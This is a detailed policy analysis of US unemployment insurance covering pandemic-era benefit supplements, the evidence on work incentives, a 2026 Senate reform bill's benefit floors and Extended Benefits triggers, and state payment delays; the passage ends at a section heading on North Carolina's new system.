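If a state replaces half of a weekly wage *w* and the federal government adds a supplement *s*, the total benefit, *w*/2 + *s*, exceeds the old wage whenever *w* is less than 2*s*. With a $600 supplement, everyone who had earned under $1,200 a week received more than their old wage, unless the state maximum reduced their regular benefit. A worker who had earned $500 a week received $850, or 170 percent of the old wage. In Mississippi, someone who had earned $1,200 received $835, or about 70 percent. The $300 supplement of 2021 lowered the break-even wage to $600.

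Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra, economists at the University of Chicago, estimated national replacement rates in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020). They built a calculator with every state's benefit rules and applied it to earnings data from a large government household survey. They found that from April to July 2020, 76 percent of workers eligible for regular benefits could receive more than their lost wages, and the median replacement rate was 145 percent.

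Adjusting for taxes and for benefits such as employer health insurance, which many people lose with their jobs, lowered the median replacement rate to 134 percent and the share above 100 percent to 69 percent. These are estimates of what the law entitled people to, and many claimants waited weeks or months for the money.

### The dispute over work incentives

If unemployment pays more than work, people have a reason to delay taking a job. Economists have long found that higher benefits lengthen unemployment. Estimates vary widely, but many imply that a 10 percent increase in benefits lengthens the average spell of unemployment by about 5 percent. The $600 supplement more than doubled the typical benefit, so by those estimates it should have kept a great many people out of work.

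Studies of 2020 found much smaller effects. *Employment Effects of Unemployment Insurance Generosity During the Pandemic* (2020), by Joseph Altonji and colleagues at Yale, used records from scheduling software for small businesses to compare workers whose replacement rates had risen a lot with workers whose rates had risen less. Those with larger increases were no more likely to leave work when the supplement began, and they returned to work at about the same pace as the others.

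In *UI Generosity and Job Acceptance* (2021), Nicolas Petrosky-Nadeau and Robert Valletta of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco did find an effect, using household survey data. They estimated that the later $300 supplement led unemployed people to turn down about one in seven job offers they would otherwise have accepted. The effect on total employment was modest because only about a quarter of the unemployed received such an offer in a given month.

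The most detailed evidence comes from bank accounts at JPMorgan Chase. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2024), Ganong, Fiona Greig and colleagues tracked when recipients found work as the supplement stopped in summer 2020 and resumed in January 2021, and compared recipients whose replacement rates changed by different amounts. People found jobs somewhat faster without the supplement, but the effect was a fraction of what earlier research would have predicted. An effect that size implies that the supplement reduced total employment by less than 1 percent.

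One explanation is that few employers were hiring in 2020, so workers rarely had a job offer to turn down. Many workers also expected their old employer to call them back. And because workers knew the supplement was temporary, they had reason to choose a lasting job over a few months of extra benefits.

#### The states that ended the programs early

By the summer of 2021, employers were hiring again, and half the states ended the $300 supplement before it expired in September. Economists could compare those states with the ones that kept it.

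*Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (2021), by Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, uses bank records from a financial app for low-income workers to track people who were receiving benefits in late April. By early August, ending benefits early had reduced the share still on benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share with jobs by 4.4 points, or about one more job for every eight people who lost benefits. The average person in the group lost $278 a week in benefits and gained $14 a week in earnings.

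In *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?* (2021), Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain used the government's monthly household survey to study states that ended benefits early. They found that the rate at which unemployed people aged 25 to 54 moved into jobs rose by about two-thirds in those states. They estimated that national unemployment would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower in July and August if every state had ended benefits early. In *Increasing Employment by Halting Pandemic Unemployment Benefits* (2022), Iris Arbogast and Bill Dupor of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that states gained roughly 30 jobs for every 100 people who left the programs.

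The studies all found that ending benefits raised employment, but their estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. A two-thirds increase in a low monthly rate can still mean that most people remain unemployed. Coombs and colleagues studied low-income people who had already been on benefits for some time, while state totals also include people who never claimed. Every study's comparison has weaknesses because governors chose to end the programs, and the states that did so tended to have lower unemployment already.

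Most of these states also ended PUA and the additional weeks of benefits, so many people lost all their benefits rather than just $300 a week. The 2021 results are therefore little help in measuring the effect of the supplement alone. The 2020 evidence is better for that purpose, but it comes from a time when few jobs were available. Together, the results make a good case for generous temporary benefits in a severe downturn, but they are weak evidence of what a permanent increase would do when employers are hiring.

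Longer unemployment can also be worthwhile, because benefits let people who are short of cash keep looking for work. Raj Chetty estimated in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2008) that this accounted for about 60 percent of the effect of benefits on how long people stayed unemployed, and that the weaker incentive to work accounted for the other 40 percent.

### Spending and poverty

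The evidence that the payments supported spending is much less contested. *The unemployment benefit boost* (2020), a JPMorgan Chase Institute paper, found that recipients roughly doubled their savings between March and July 2020. After the $600 payments stopped, their spending fell by 14 percent in August, and they used up about two-thirds of the savings they had built up. Coombs and colleagues found a similar pattern a year later, when recipients in states that ended benefits early cut their spending by $145 a week, about half of the benefits they lost.

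Unemployment insurance also kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020, according to the Census Bureau's *The Supplemental Poverty Measure* (2021). That figure covers all unemployment benefits, including PUA, so the supplement accounts for only part of it. The calculation also leaves out any extra work people would have done without the benefits. The employment studies suggest this overstates the effect, though probably not by much for 2020.

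A flat payment is particularly effective against poverty because it gives low earners the most relative to their wages. That is also why the $600 payment pushed so many replacement rates above 100 percent. Paying a percentage of wages would avoid this but leave the lowest-paid workers with less than the $600 did.

### The bill's two floors

The 2026 U.S. Senate draft bill would require states to pay regular weekly benefits of at least 75 percent of a claimant's average weekly earnings in the best quarter of the base period (the quarter's total divided by 13), or the state maximum if that is lower. The maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The Labor Department would determine that wage every October for claims starting the next year, so a maximum could no longer stay frozen for decades, as Florida's has.

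A worker who earned $22,750 in her best quarter made $1,750 a week, and 75 percent of that is $1,312.50. But if the average wage in her state is $1,300 a week, the state could set its maximum weekly benefit at about $867, which is about half her old wage. Only workers who earned up to about $1,156 a week, or $60,000 a year, would get the full 75 percent in that state.

The table shows what she would receive in three states if she earned the same amount in every quarter. The current figures come from the Labor Department and the Washington agency, and those for Oregon, Wyden's home state, come from Thomas & Company. The Mississippi figure under the bill is based on an assumed average wage of about $950 a week.

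| State | Current maximum | Her benefit now | Lowest maximum under the bill | Her benefit under the bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mississippi | $235 | $235 (13%) | about $630 | about $630 (36%) |
| Oregon | $902 | $902 (52%) | $940 | $940 (54%) |
| Washington | $1,208 | $875 (50%) | $1,279 | $1,279 (73%) |

She would gain about $400 a week in both Mississippi and Washington. The increase comes from the higher maximum in Mississippi and mostly from the new formula in Washington, where her current benefit is well below the limit. The bill would change little for her in Oregon because the state already has a generous formula and a high maximum.

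For low earners in most states, the 75 percent rule matters more than the maximum. In Mississippi, the weekly benefit for a worker who earned $400 a week would rise from $200 to $300. The rule would not help the same worker in Washington, because the state's minimum benefit of $383 already exceeds $300. The bill would leave large differences between states, because two-thirds of the average wage is twice as much in Washington as in Mississippi. Living costs also differ, but probably not by that much.

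The bill would base benefits on the best quarter alone, which favors people with uneven earnings. A construction worker who earns $15,000 in the summer quarter and $5,000 in each of the other three averages $577 a week over the year. The formula would give him $865 a week, or 150 percent of his average wage, if the state maximum allowed it. Some current formulas also favor uneven earnings, but at a 50 percent rate he would get 100 percent of his average wage. Using the average of the two best quarters, as Washington State does now, would reduce the problem.

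Most other claimants would still receive less than they earned, so the floors would not repeat the most criticized feature of the $600 supplement. But the floors would be permanent, and the increases could be very large in states with low maximums. A rise from $235 to $630 is far larger than the changes that most pre-pandemic studies measured. The increases would probably affect how long people stay unemployed, but no existing study reliably estimates by how much. Employers would pay for most of the increase through state taxes.

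#### Benefits for people with some work

The bill would also let claimants keep more of their benefit while working part-time. States would have to ignore weekly earnings of up to one-third of the weekly benefit, whereas Mississippi now ignores only $40. In a state that deducts every dollar above the one-third threshold, someone with a $600 benefit who earned $300 would lose $100 of the benefit and have $800 in total.

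States could still stop the payment entirely once earnings reached the full weekly benefit. The same claimant would have about $800 in total if she earned $599, but could have just $600 if she earned $600. This drop is proportionally smaller than the one in the Jobseeker Allowance, but it has the same cause and remedy.

### Full replacement in an emergency

The new draft includes an emergency increase and a dependents' allowance. The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) details both, though Wyden may have changed some of the terms since.

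Under the 2025 bill, the replacement rate would rise from 75 to 100 percent when the government declares a public health emergency or the president declares a major disaster or emergency in a state. The federal government would pay for the increase and the cost of administering it. Wyden wanted something close to this in 2020.

The state maximum would still apply, so the increase would be much narrower than Senator Bennet's office suggests when it describes a replacement rate of 100 percent. With a maximum of $867, a worker who had earned $500 a week would get $500 instead of $375. A worker who had earned $867 would gain the most, about $217. Anyone who had earned more than $1,156 would gain nothing, because the ordinary 75 percent rule would already bring them to the maximum. In 2020, by contrast, everyone received the $600.

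The conditions for the increase are poorly matched to unemployment. Neither a financial crisis nor mass layoffs caused by AI would trigger it. Yet the 2025 bill would have kept benefits at full replacement until the COVID-19 public health emergency ended in May 2023, more than a year after unemployment had fallen below 4 percent. Read literally, it would also have required full replacement nationwide throughout the public health emergency over opioids, which the government declared in 2017 and was still renewing in 2025.

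Disasters raise a similar problem. A hurricane that damages a few counties could increase benefits across the whole state, and the bill gives no date on which a disaster period ends. Tying the increase to the unemployment rate, as the bill does for additional weeks of benefits, would fix most of this. Congress could keep a separate rule for the first weeks of a sudden shutdown, before unemployment figures are available.

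### The dependents' allowance

States would also have to add $25 a week for each dependent, rising with inflation from 2028. Thirteen states already pay something for dependents. Pennsylvania adds $5 a week for the first and $3 for the second, while Maine and Massachusetts add $25 for each. The 2025 bill doesn't limit the number of dependents. It covers children under 18, full-time students under 24, nonworking spouses, older relatives at home who don't work, and disabled relatives in the claimant's care.

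For low-paid parents, the allowance could matter as much as the new formula. A worker who earned $400 a week and has a nonworking spouse and three children would get $300 plus $100, which would fully replace her wage. In an emergency she would get $500, or 125 percent of her wage. The full-replacement rule would therefore not prevent benefits from exceeding wages, though few families would be in that position.

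The bill's text allows states to withdraw money for the allowance from their unemployment funds but provides no federal money for it. Unless Congress changes that, states would probably have to pay for the allowance, although Bennet's office calls it a federal benefit.

### Whether states could run the new rules

Most states should be able to manage the new formula because they already have each claimant's quarterly wages. Mississippi, for example, would mainly need to change its divisor from 26 to about 17.3. States that use annual wages would have more to change. Raising a state's maximum benefit is easier than changing its formula, and New York did it within weeks.

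The emergency increase would use the same wage records, with a divisor of 13. A percentage was impractical in 2020 because states lacked the time to program and test it. That July, Senate Republicans proposed replacing the $600 with a supplement that would bring benefits to 70 percent of wages. The National Association of State Workforce Agencies warned that most states would need eight to twenty weeks or longer to make the change. Under the bill, states could build and test the calculation before an emergency, although this would be harder for those that still run old systems.

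States would also have to record the federal share of each payment separately so that the Treasury could reimburse them. Mistakes in these records would affect the accounts more than the claimants, who could be paid while the state agency corrected the errors.

The dependents' allowance is likely to cause more trouble. Most states don't collect information on dependents for unemployment claims, and wage records contain none. An agency would have to check whether a child is a full-time student or whether a disabled relative in another household is in the claimant's care. If it checked every case before paying, it could delay benefits for the families the allowance is meant to help. Paying the basic benefit first and adding the allowance later would avoid that, and the 2025 bill would let the Labor Department write such a rule.

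## How long benefits last

Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks, a custom that federal law has never required. Early state programs often paid for less time. From the 1960s until 2011, every state offered at least 26 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service, and two offered slightly more. Just before the pandemic, ten states paid for fewer than 26 weeks, according to OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2021), and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counted 13 in April 2024. There are now 16, so regular benefits are less adequate in this respect than in early 2020.

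### States that pay fewer weeks

The first cuts followed the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, which emptied many state trust funds and left employers facing higher taxes to refill them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Maximum weeks of unemployment insurance benefits, by states that cut benefits duration* gives the dates. Missouri and South Carolina cut their maximums to 20 weeks in the spring of 2011, and Michigan did the same in January 2012. Florida, Georgia and North Carolina adopted sliding scales between January 2012 and July 2013. Iowa cut its maximum from 26 weeks to 16 in July 2022. Michigan, the main exception to the trend, now pays up to 26 weeks again.

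The table shows the current maximums below 26 weeks, from Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*

| Maximum weeks | States |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Tennessee |
| 14 | Alabama, Georgia |
| 16 | Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Oklahoma |
| 20 or 21 | Idaho, Missouri, South Carolina |
| 24 | Arizona, Montana |

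Ten of these states tie the maximum to the state unemployment rate, and an eleventh, Oklahoma, ties it to the number of claims. The idea is that people need less time to find work when jobs are plentiful. In a sudden recession, however, the adjustment can come too late. Florida sets its maximum once a year, using the unemployment rate from the previous July through September. Floridians who lost their jobs in spring 2020 therefore got 12 weeks, although unemployment reached about 14 percent. The maximum rose to 19 weeks in January 2021, after the rate had fallen by more than half.

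Even in states with a 26-week maximum, many claimants get fewer weeks. Only nine jurisdictions, including New York and Illinois, give every eligible claimant 26 weeks. Most others limit total benefits to a fraction of base-period earnings. If the limit is one-third, someone who earned $1,000 a week for half the year can collect about $8,670, which lasts about 17 weeks at $500 a week.

The 2026 bill would end both practices by January 1, 2028. The Senate draft prohibits any formula that gives a claimant fewer than 26 weeks, so the 26-week minimum would apply to each person, not just to the state's maximum.

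Under the bill, people with short work histories could receive more in benefits than they had earned. The graduate who lost her first job after 17 weeks had earned $11,900, and the bill's formula would give her about $502 a week, or $13,050 over 26 weeks. *Why Every State Should Pay 26 Weeks of UI Benefits*, from the National Employment Law Project, notes that policy debates traditionally assumed that benefit weeks should depend on how long a claimant had worked. The bill abandons that principle. Congress could keep some of it by requiring 26 weeks only for people who had worked for at least half the base period, but this would exclude many of the workers the new eligibility rules are meant to help.

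### How Extended Benefits start and stop

Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 to add weeks of benefits automatically when unemployment is high. A state must start paying them when its unemployment figures meet a trigger. Federal law requires every state to use one trigger and lets states adopt others.

The required trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of the workers the program covers. The rate must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks. It must also be at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years, a condition called the look-back test. States may add a second version with no look-back test, but it requires a rate of 6 percent.

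The other optional trigger uses the total unemployment rate, which counts everyone who is out of work and looking. When the three-month average reaches 6.5 percent, workers can get up to 13 more weeks of benefits, and at 8 percent they can get up to 20 more. The rate must also be at least 110 percent of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years.

The insured rate is a poor measure of need because it leaves out unemployed people who do not receive regular benefits. If one-third of a state's unemployed receive regular benefits, an insured rate of 5 percent means a total unemployment rate of roughly 15 percent. The insured rate also drops when claimants run out of regular benefits, even if they have not found work. So the states with the strictest rules and shortest benefits are the least likely to meet the required trigger.

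The two rates can move in opposite directions. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent over 2025, while the number of people who applied and became eligible for benefits fell by 12.8 percent, according to NELP's *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment*. In Arkansas, West Virginia and Arizona, unemployment rose by more than half a percentage point and the number of people collecting benefits fell by more than 20 percent.

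States with shorter regular benefits also provide fewer extra weeks. Extended Benefits last half as long as the state's regular benefits or 13 weeks, whichever is less. A state that pays 26 weeks adds 13, for a total of 39, while a state that pays 12 adds six, for a total of 18. At the higher level of unemployment, the limit on extra weeks is 80 percent of the regular weeks, which is fewer than ten weeks in a state that pays 12.

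The federal government and the state trust fund normally each pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which gives states a financial reason not to adopt the optional triggers. Claimants face stricter rules than for regular benefits. They must have worked the equivalent of 20 full-time weeks in the base period, and they lose benefits if they refuse any job within their capabilities.

Once Extended Benefits start, they must stay available for at least 13 weeks. The Congressional Research Service explains that when a state no longer meets a trigger, all payments stop at once, even for people who have used only part of their extra weeks. The program must then normally stay off for at least 13 weeks, even if unemployment rises again.

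### The extensions of 2020 and 2021

Extended Benefits became available fairly quickly in the pandemic, starting on May 10, 2020, in California and by early summer in most states. Congress had offered in March to pay the full cost temporarily. But the benefits were too short for a crisis of unknown length, particularly in states with few weeks of regular benefits, and they could stop while many people were still out of work.

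The look-back test was one reason. Suppose a state's insured rate was 1 percent in mid-2019 and 13 percent in mid-2020. The average is 7 percent, so the state would need 8.4 percent in mid-2021 to meet the required trigger. A rate of 6 percent, several times the normal level, would not be enough because the year before had been worse.

The CARES Act's temporary extension, Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation, initially added 13 weeks of payments between regular benefits and Extended Benefits. For a worker whose first payment covered the week of March 22, 2020, regular benefits and the 13 added weeks would have lasted until December 19 in a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits, but only until September 12 in a state with 12. If Extended Benefits were available in the 12-week state, they would have lasted six more weeks, until October 24, and the worker would then have had nothing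 for two months.

The law Trump signed on December 27 added 11 weeks to the extension but did not pay for the weeks already missed. It also raised the limit for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance from 39 weeks to 50, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Claimants were still legally entitled to benefits during the pause in payments that followed. But Evermore writes that many entered the new year unsure whether they could cover their expenses, and that those without savings suffered most.

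In March 2021, the American Rescue Plan Act extended the maximum to 53 weeks, enough to support someone laid off at the start of the pandemic until the program closed. The change confused people who had already moved to Extended Benefits. The Labor Department told states that these claimants had to use up their Extended Benefits before returning to the pandemic program. Both programs paid the same weekly amount, so the rule made little difference to claimants' incomes, but it added work for state agencies.

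The Century Foundation estimated in August 2021 that roughly 7.5 million people would lose all their benefits when the pandemic programs ended in the remaining states that September. Full federal funding of Extended Benefits, a permanent program, ended at the same time as the pandemic programs. Thirteen states had adopted the total unemployment trigger only for as long as that funding lasted, so Extended Benefits became weaker in those states when it ended. No state has paid Extended Benefits for any week since April 9, 2022.

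### The new triggers

The ten section headings on Extended Benefits in the 2026 draft match those in the 2025 bill. The details below come from the 2025 Senate text, and Wyden may have changed some of them for the 2026 draft.

Full federal funding would remove the states' main reason to avoid sensitive triggers, and the triggers would become mandatory. A state would add 13 weeks of benefits when its three-month average unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent, 26 weeks at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. If the national average reached one of these levels, every state would add the matching number of weeks.

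Every state would also add 13 weeks when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. This closely resembles the Sahm rule, a recession indicator named after the economist Claudia Sahm. The insured unemployment rate trigger would stay at 5 percent but no longer have a look-back test, and the rate would include people on Extended Benefits.

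The bill would also end the penalty for states with short regular benefits by giving claimants the larger of 13 weeks or half their regular weeks, instead of the smaller. It would abolish the special rules on work history and job searches, as well as the 13-week break required before a state can restart the program.

When a state's extra weeks ended, people with money left in their accounts could keep drawing it for up to six months. The summary by Senator Bennet's office omits this limit and describes the payments as continuing until the account is empty.

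#### A state that goes from 4 to 8.5 percent

Suppose a state's unemployment rate is 4 percent in January, rises by half a point each month to 8.5 percent in October, and stays there. The national rate does the same, and one-third of the state's unemployed receive regular benefits. Each month's state figures come out about three weeks after the month ends. The table shows how many extra weeks of benefits would be available if the state's regular benefits last 26 weeks.

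| Figures published | Three-month average | Current law, required trigger only | Current law, with total unemployment trigger | 2025 bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late April | 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Late June | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Late August | 6.5% | 0 | 13 | 26 |
| Late October | 7.5% | 0 | 13 | 39 |
| Late November | 8.0% | 0 | 20 | 39 |
| Late January | 8.5% | 0 | 20 | 52 |

Payments normally begin about three weeks after a state meets a trigger. A worker laid off at the start of February would use up her regular benefits by early August. Under current law, she would get nothing more if her state used only the required trigger, because the state's insured unemployment rate would never reach even 3 percent. With the total unemployment trigger, she would wait about six weeks for her next payment. If her state paid only 12 weeks of regular benefits, she would run out in late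 April, and even with that trigger she would wait nearly five months for six more weeks of benefits.

Under the bill, the extra weeks would already be available when her regular benefits ended. Her account would grow to 39 weeks by mid-November, enough to last until about the end of the following April. The rapid-rise trigger matters most for people in states that now pay 12 weeks, since it would take effect months before the state reached 6.5 percent unemployment.

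The table probably understates how many extra weeks the bill would provide. Another provision adds 13 weeks when the rapid-rise trigger and one of the unemployment-level triggers are on together, in addition to the increases for high unemployment. A literal reading gives 26 extra weeks in late June and 65 by late January. Bennet's office does not mention this in its summary, so the sponsors may not have intended the full increase.

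#### Whether the maximum is 52 weeks or 78

CBS News says the 2026 bill would double the length of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps. Blake reports that benefits could last 52 weeks, compared with 26 now, at an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent. In both accounts, 52 weeks is the total length of benefits.

Under the 2025 bill, Extended Benefits (EB) alone last 52 weeks. They begin after regular benefits end, so a claimant with 26 regular weeks could receive 78 weeks in all, or 91 if the additional 13 weeks apply. Bennet's office may have contributed to the confusion by writing that "52 total weeks of EB are available." The mistake seems to date back to the first draft in 2021, which OnLabor also described as extending benefits to 52 weeks.

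Unless Wyden has changed the rule but kept the same threshold and number of weeks, the bill would triple the maximum in most states, to 78 weeks, when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. In a state that now pays for at most 12 weeks, that would be more than six times the regular maximum.

#### What would change at current unemployment rates

About 2 million Americans have been unemployed for at least six months, according to *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026). The new triggers would do little for most of them. In November, The Daily Chronicle's *More Oregonians are using up their jobless benefits* reported that thousands of people in Wyden's state use up their benefits each month. Yet Oregon already pays 26 weeks, and its unemployment rate averaged 5.1 percent in the spring, too low for the proposed state trigger. Some people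 who have used up their benefits might qualify for the Jobseeker Allowance, which would be open to people with no remaining right to regular benefits.

By contrast, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, with unemployment rates of 5.7 and 6.1 percent, would have met the trigger. Without a look-back test, places where unemployment is always fairly high could have Extended Benefits almost permanently. That would help people in weak job markets, but it would turn a recession program into a regular federal subsidy for some areas.

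### Whether longer benefits lengthen unemployment

Longer benefits give people less reason to accept a job quickly. In *The Impact of the Potential Duration of Unemployment Benefits on the Duration of Unemployment* (1990), Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer used American claims records from around 1980 to estimate that each additional week of available benefits lengthened unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. They estimated that raising the limit from 12 weeks to 26 would lengthen the average spell of unemployment by a little over two weeks. They also found that people left unemployment at a much higher rate just before their benefits ran out.

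A more recent test came in 2011, when Missouri cut regular benefits by six weeks. Because federal extensions depended on the length of regular benefits, new claimants lost 16 weeks in all, from 73 to 57. In *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (2018), Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas compared people who filed just before and just after the change. They estimated that each lost week shortened the time without work by about 0.3 weeks. The state's unemployment rate also fell by about as much as that estimate would predict, so the people who went back to work sooner do not seem to have taken jobs from others.

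National studies of the Great Recession mostly find that extending benefits had small effects, even though benefits in some states lasted up to 99 weeks. In *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession* (2011), Jesse Rothstein estimated that the extensions raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in early 2011. He attributed at least half of this increase to people who kept looking for work instead of giving up. Claimants must search for work to receive benefits, so longer benefits can raise the unemployment rate without reducing the number of people with jobs.

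*The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (2019), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis, separates the effect of longer benefits from the effect of a weak economy. States sometimes received extra weeks of benefits because early estimates had overstated their unemployment. The economists compared these states with others whose economies were similar but whose estimates had been more accurate, and concluded that the extensions raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points.

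The largest estimates come from the end of the Great Recession program, which Congress let expire in December 2013. Marcus Hagedorn, Iourii Manovskii and Kurt Mitman compared neighboring counties across state borders and estimated in *The Impact of Unemployment Benefit Extensions on Employment* (2015) that the expiration led about 2 million more people to find work in 2014. They argue that generous benefits push up the wages workers ask for, which leads employers to create fewer jobs. But in *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Aggregate Employment* (2021), Christopher Boone, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues also compared border counties, using employers' payroll records, and found no significant effect on employment.

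Most of this evidence supports adding weeks of benefits in a recession, though Missouri is a reason for caution because its unemployment was high when the cut took effect. In *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (2012), Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender used German data and found that an extra month of benefits lengthened time without work only slightly less in recessions than in good times. But many more people used up their ordinary benefits in recessions, so the extra month protected more people for a similar loss of work, which helps explain why extensions are more worthwhile then.

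That reasoning gives less support to the permanent 26-week floor, which would apply even when jobs are plentiful. The case for the floor has to rest more on helping people who still cannot find work after 12 weeks and on giving workers time to find a suitable job.

### Automatic and temporary extensions

Congress has temporarily extended unemployment benefits in every major recession since 1958. Supporters of automatic triggers can reasonably argue that Congress should write the rules in advance, since it nearly always acts eventually. States could then prepare their computer systems, and claimants would know what to expect.

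The political delays of 2020 had precedents. The extension passed in 2008 lapsed several times in 2010, once for about seven weeks. It expired in most states on December 28, 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), and about 1.3 million people immediately lost benefits. Automatic federal budget cuts had already reduced payments that year. The 2025 bill would exempt Extended Benefits from such cuts.

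National unemployment averaged about 7 percent in the three months before the program expired. Under the 2025 bill's schedule, claimants in every state would still have had access to 26 extra weeks of benefits. In September 2021, the most recent three-month average was about 5.7 percent, so claimants would have had at least 13 extra weeks.

Automatic rules can also end benefits too early or extend them unnecessarily. In 2010, the look-back test began to threaten Extended Benefits because unemployment had stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising. Congress had to let states compare their rates with a third, earlier year. The bill's rapid-rise trigger could extend benefits when there is no recession. In July 2024, the national average unemployment rate rose just over half a point above its low of the previous year, which would have been enough to add 13 weeks of benefits in every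 state, but the economy kept growing. Unnecessary extensions would cost relatively little if few people were using up their regular benefits. The trigger would be harder to justify in states such as South Dakota, where unemployment was only 2 percent this spring. Congress could also require a minimum state unemployment rate, though this would delay help in states that enter a recession with low unemployment.

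Congress can also cut back a permanent program. Extended Benefits once had a national trigger, and the insured unemployment rate included people receiving Extended Benefits. In 1981, mainly to save money, Congress removed both features, raised the required insured rate from 4 to 5 percent and added the 20-week work requirement. The 2025 bill would reverse all of these changes except the higher rate, but a later Congress could reimpose the restrictions.

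## Why payments were late in 2020 and what has been rebuilt

In 2020, many people who qualified for unemployment benefits waited weeks or months for their first payment. States made about 88 percent of first payments on time in the year before the pandemic. That share fell to 59 percent in the year to March 2022 and recovered to only 75 percent three years later. These national averages appear in the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up* (2026), which compares the state's record with Labor Department data.

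Federal rules call for states to make at least 87 percent of first payments within 14 days of the end of the first payable week. States that pay for the first week of unemployment get 21 days. Either way, the deadline falls about four weeks after the claim begins, so an on-time payment can still arrive after the rent is due.

The measure covers only payments that states have made, so it leaves out eligible people who gave up and those the state wrongly rejected. Claimants who are still waiting don't count as late until they get their money, so a backlog can lower the figures long after the rush of claims that caused it.

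### Where claims got stuck

For many people, the trouble began when they applied, because websites crashed and callers could not get through. Few states had tested whether their systems could handle a very large number of claims, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *DOL Needs to Further Help States Overcome IT Modernization Challenges* (2023). Florida's website failed so often that the state turned to paper applications in April 2020. Older systems also added to the calls. State officials had told GAO in 2016 that claimants who couldn't check their claims online had to phone instead, which took up a lot of staff time.

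Many states ran unemployment insurance on software from the 1970s and 1980s, some of it written in COBOL, a programming language introduced in 1959. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. Programmers had to add the new federal programs to these systems while they handled record numbers of claims. Officials in 17 of 50 states and territories told the Labor Department's inspector general that their systems could not carry out parts of the CARES Act.

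Old software explains only part of the delay, though. States with older systems started the program that added weeks of benefits an average of 15 days later than states with modern ones, and started PUA an average of eight days later. Someone who waited three months was probably delayed at a later stage.

That stage was often manual review. In North Carolina, the computer automatically approves a claim for payment if it finds no problem. If the claimant's wages look too low or the reason for leaving the job is unclear, an employee has to review the claim and may ask for more information. According to the Department of Labor, the federal target is to decide 80 percent of such questions within 21 days of detecting them.

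The size of the backlog depends on how many claims the staff can decide. Suppose an agency normally receives and decides 1,000 disputed claims a week. For eight weeks it receives 10,000 a week and, with overtime and new staff, decides 2,000 a week. It now has 64,000 undecided claims. Even if new cases immediately fall back to 1,000 a week and the extra staff stay, the agency needs another 64 weeks to catch up. This slow recovery is probably one reason payments were even later in the second year of the pandemic than in the first.

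Few agencies could have doubled their output quickly. Federal funding for administration depends partly on the number of claims, so as unemployment fell after the Great Recession, funding dropped from about $3.2 billion in fiscal 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019, or about 32 percent after adjusting for inflation. The CARES Act made hiring easier, but new examiners had to learn their state's rules before they could decide disputed claims.

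Claimants who appealed a denial had to wait again. In August 2022, appeals still took nearly four months on average, about four times as long as the federal standard allows, according to The Century Foundation.

### On-time payments since 2020

The table shows the share of first payments that met the federal deadline, using the North Carolina auditor's figures.

| Year to March | National average | North Carolina |
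| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 88.3% | 70.3% |
| 2021 | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| 2022 | 58.6% | 67.1% |
| 2023 | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| 2024 | 71.7% | 60.1% |
| 2025 | 75.4% | 71.5% |

The Great Recession delayed payments much less than the pandemic did. The national average share of payments made on time fell from 87.5 percent in the year to March 2008 to 81.6 percent two years later. The average reached 87 percent in only five of the 21 years through March 2025, so the 88 percent just before the pandemic was unusually high. Late payment was already a familiar problem, and the pandemic made it far worse.

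The number of claims doesn't explain the slow recovery. In 2022, new applications fell to their lowest level in five decades, yet only 15 states met the standard that August, according to The Century Foundation. Backlogs, staff turnover and tighter identity checks may all have contributed, but the national figures don't separate their effects.

Payments may have sped up further since March 2025. Citizen Portal's *Delaware labor officials say backlog fell to about 1,999*, a machine-written summary of a January 2026 hearing, reports that legislative analysts put the national average for 2025 at about 83 percent. If that figure is right and comparable with earlier ones, states have reversed most of the decline in on-time payments. Delaware still misses the standard.

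States differ widely in how quickly they pay. Michigan made 89 percent of first payments within 21 days in 2025 and resolved most first-level appeals in about 24 days, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*. But it got about 21 percent of payments wrong. New York paid only 64 percent of eligible claimants on time in the first half of 2025. Only six states were slower, according to Rock (2025), in *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’*. In Massachusetts, 49 percent of first payments went out within 35 days in October 2025, a much easier test than the federal one. CommonWealth Beacon found that the share rose to nearly 74 percent in December, but the state still ranked near the bottom nationally.

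### North Carolina's new system

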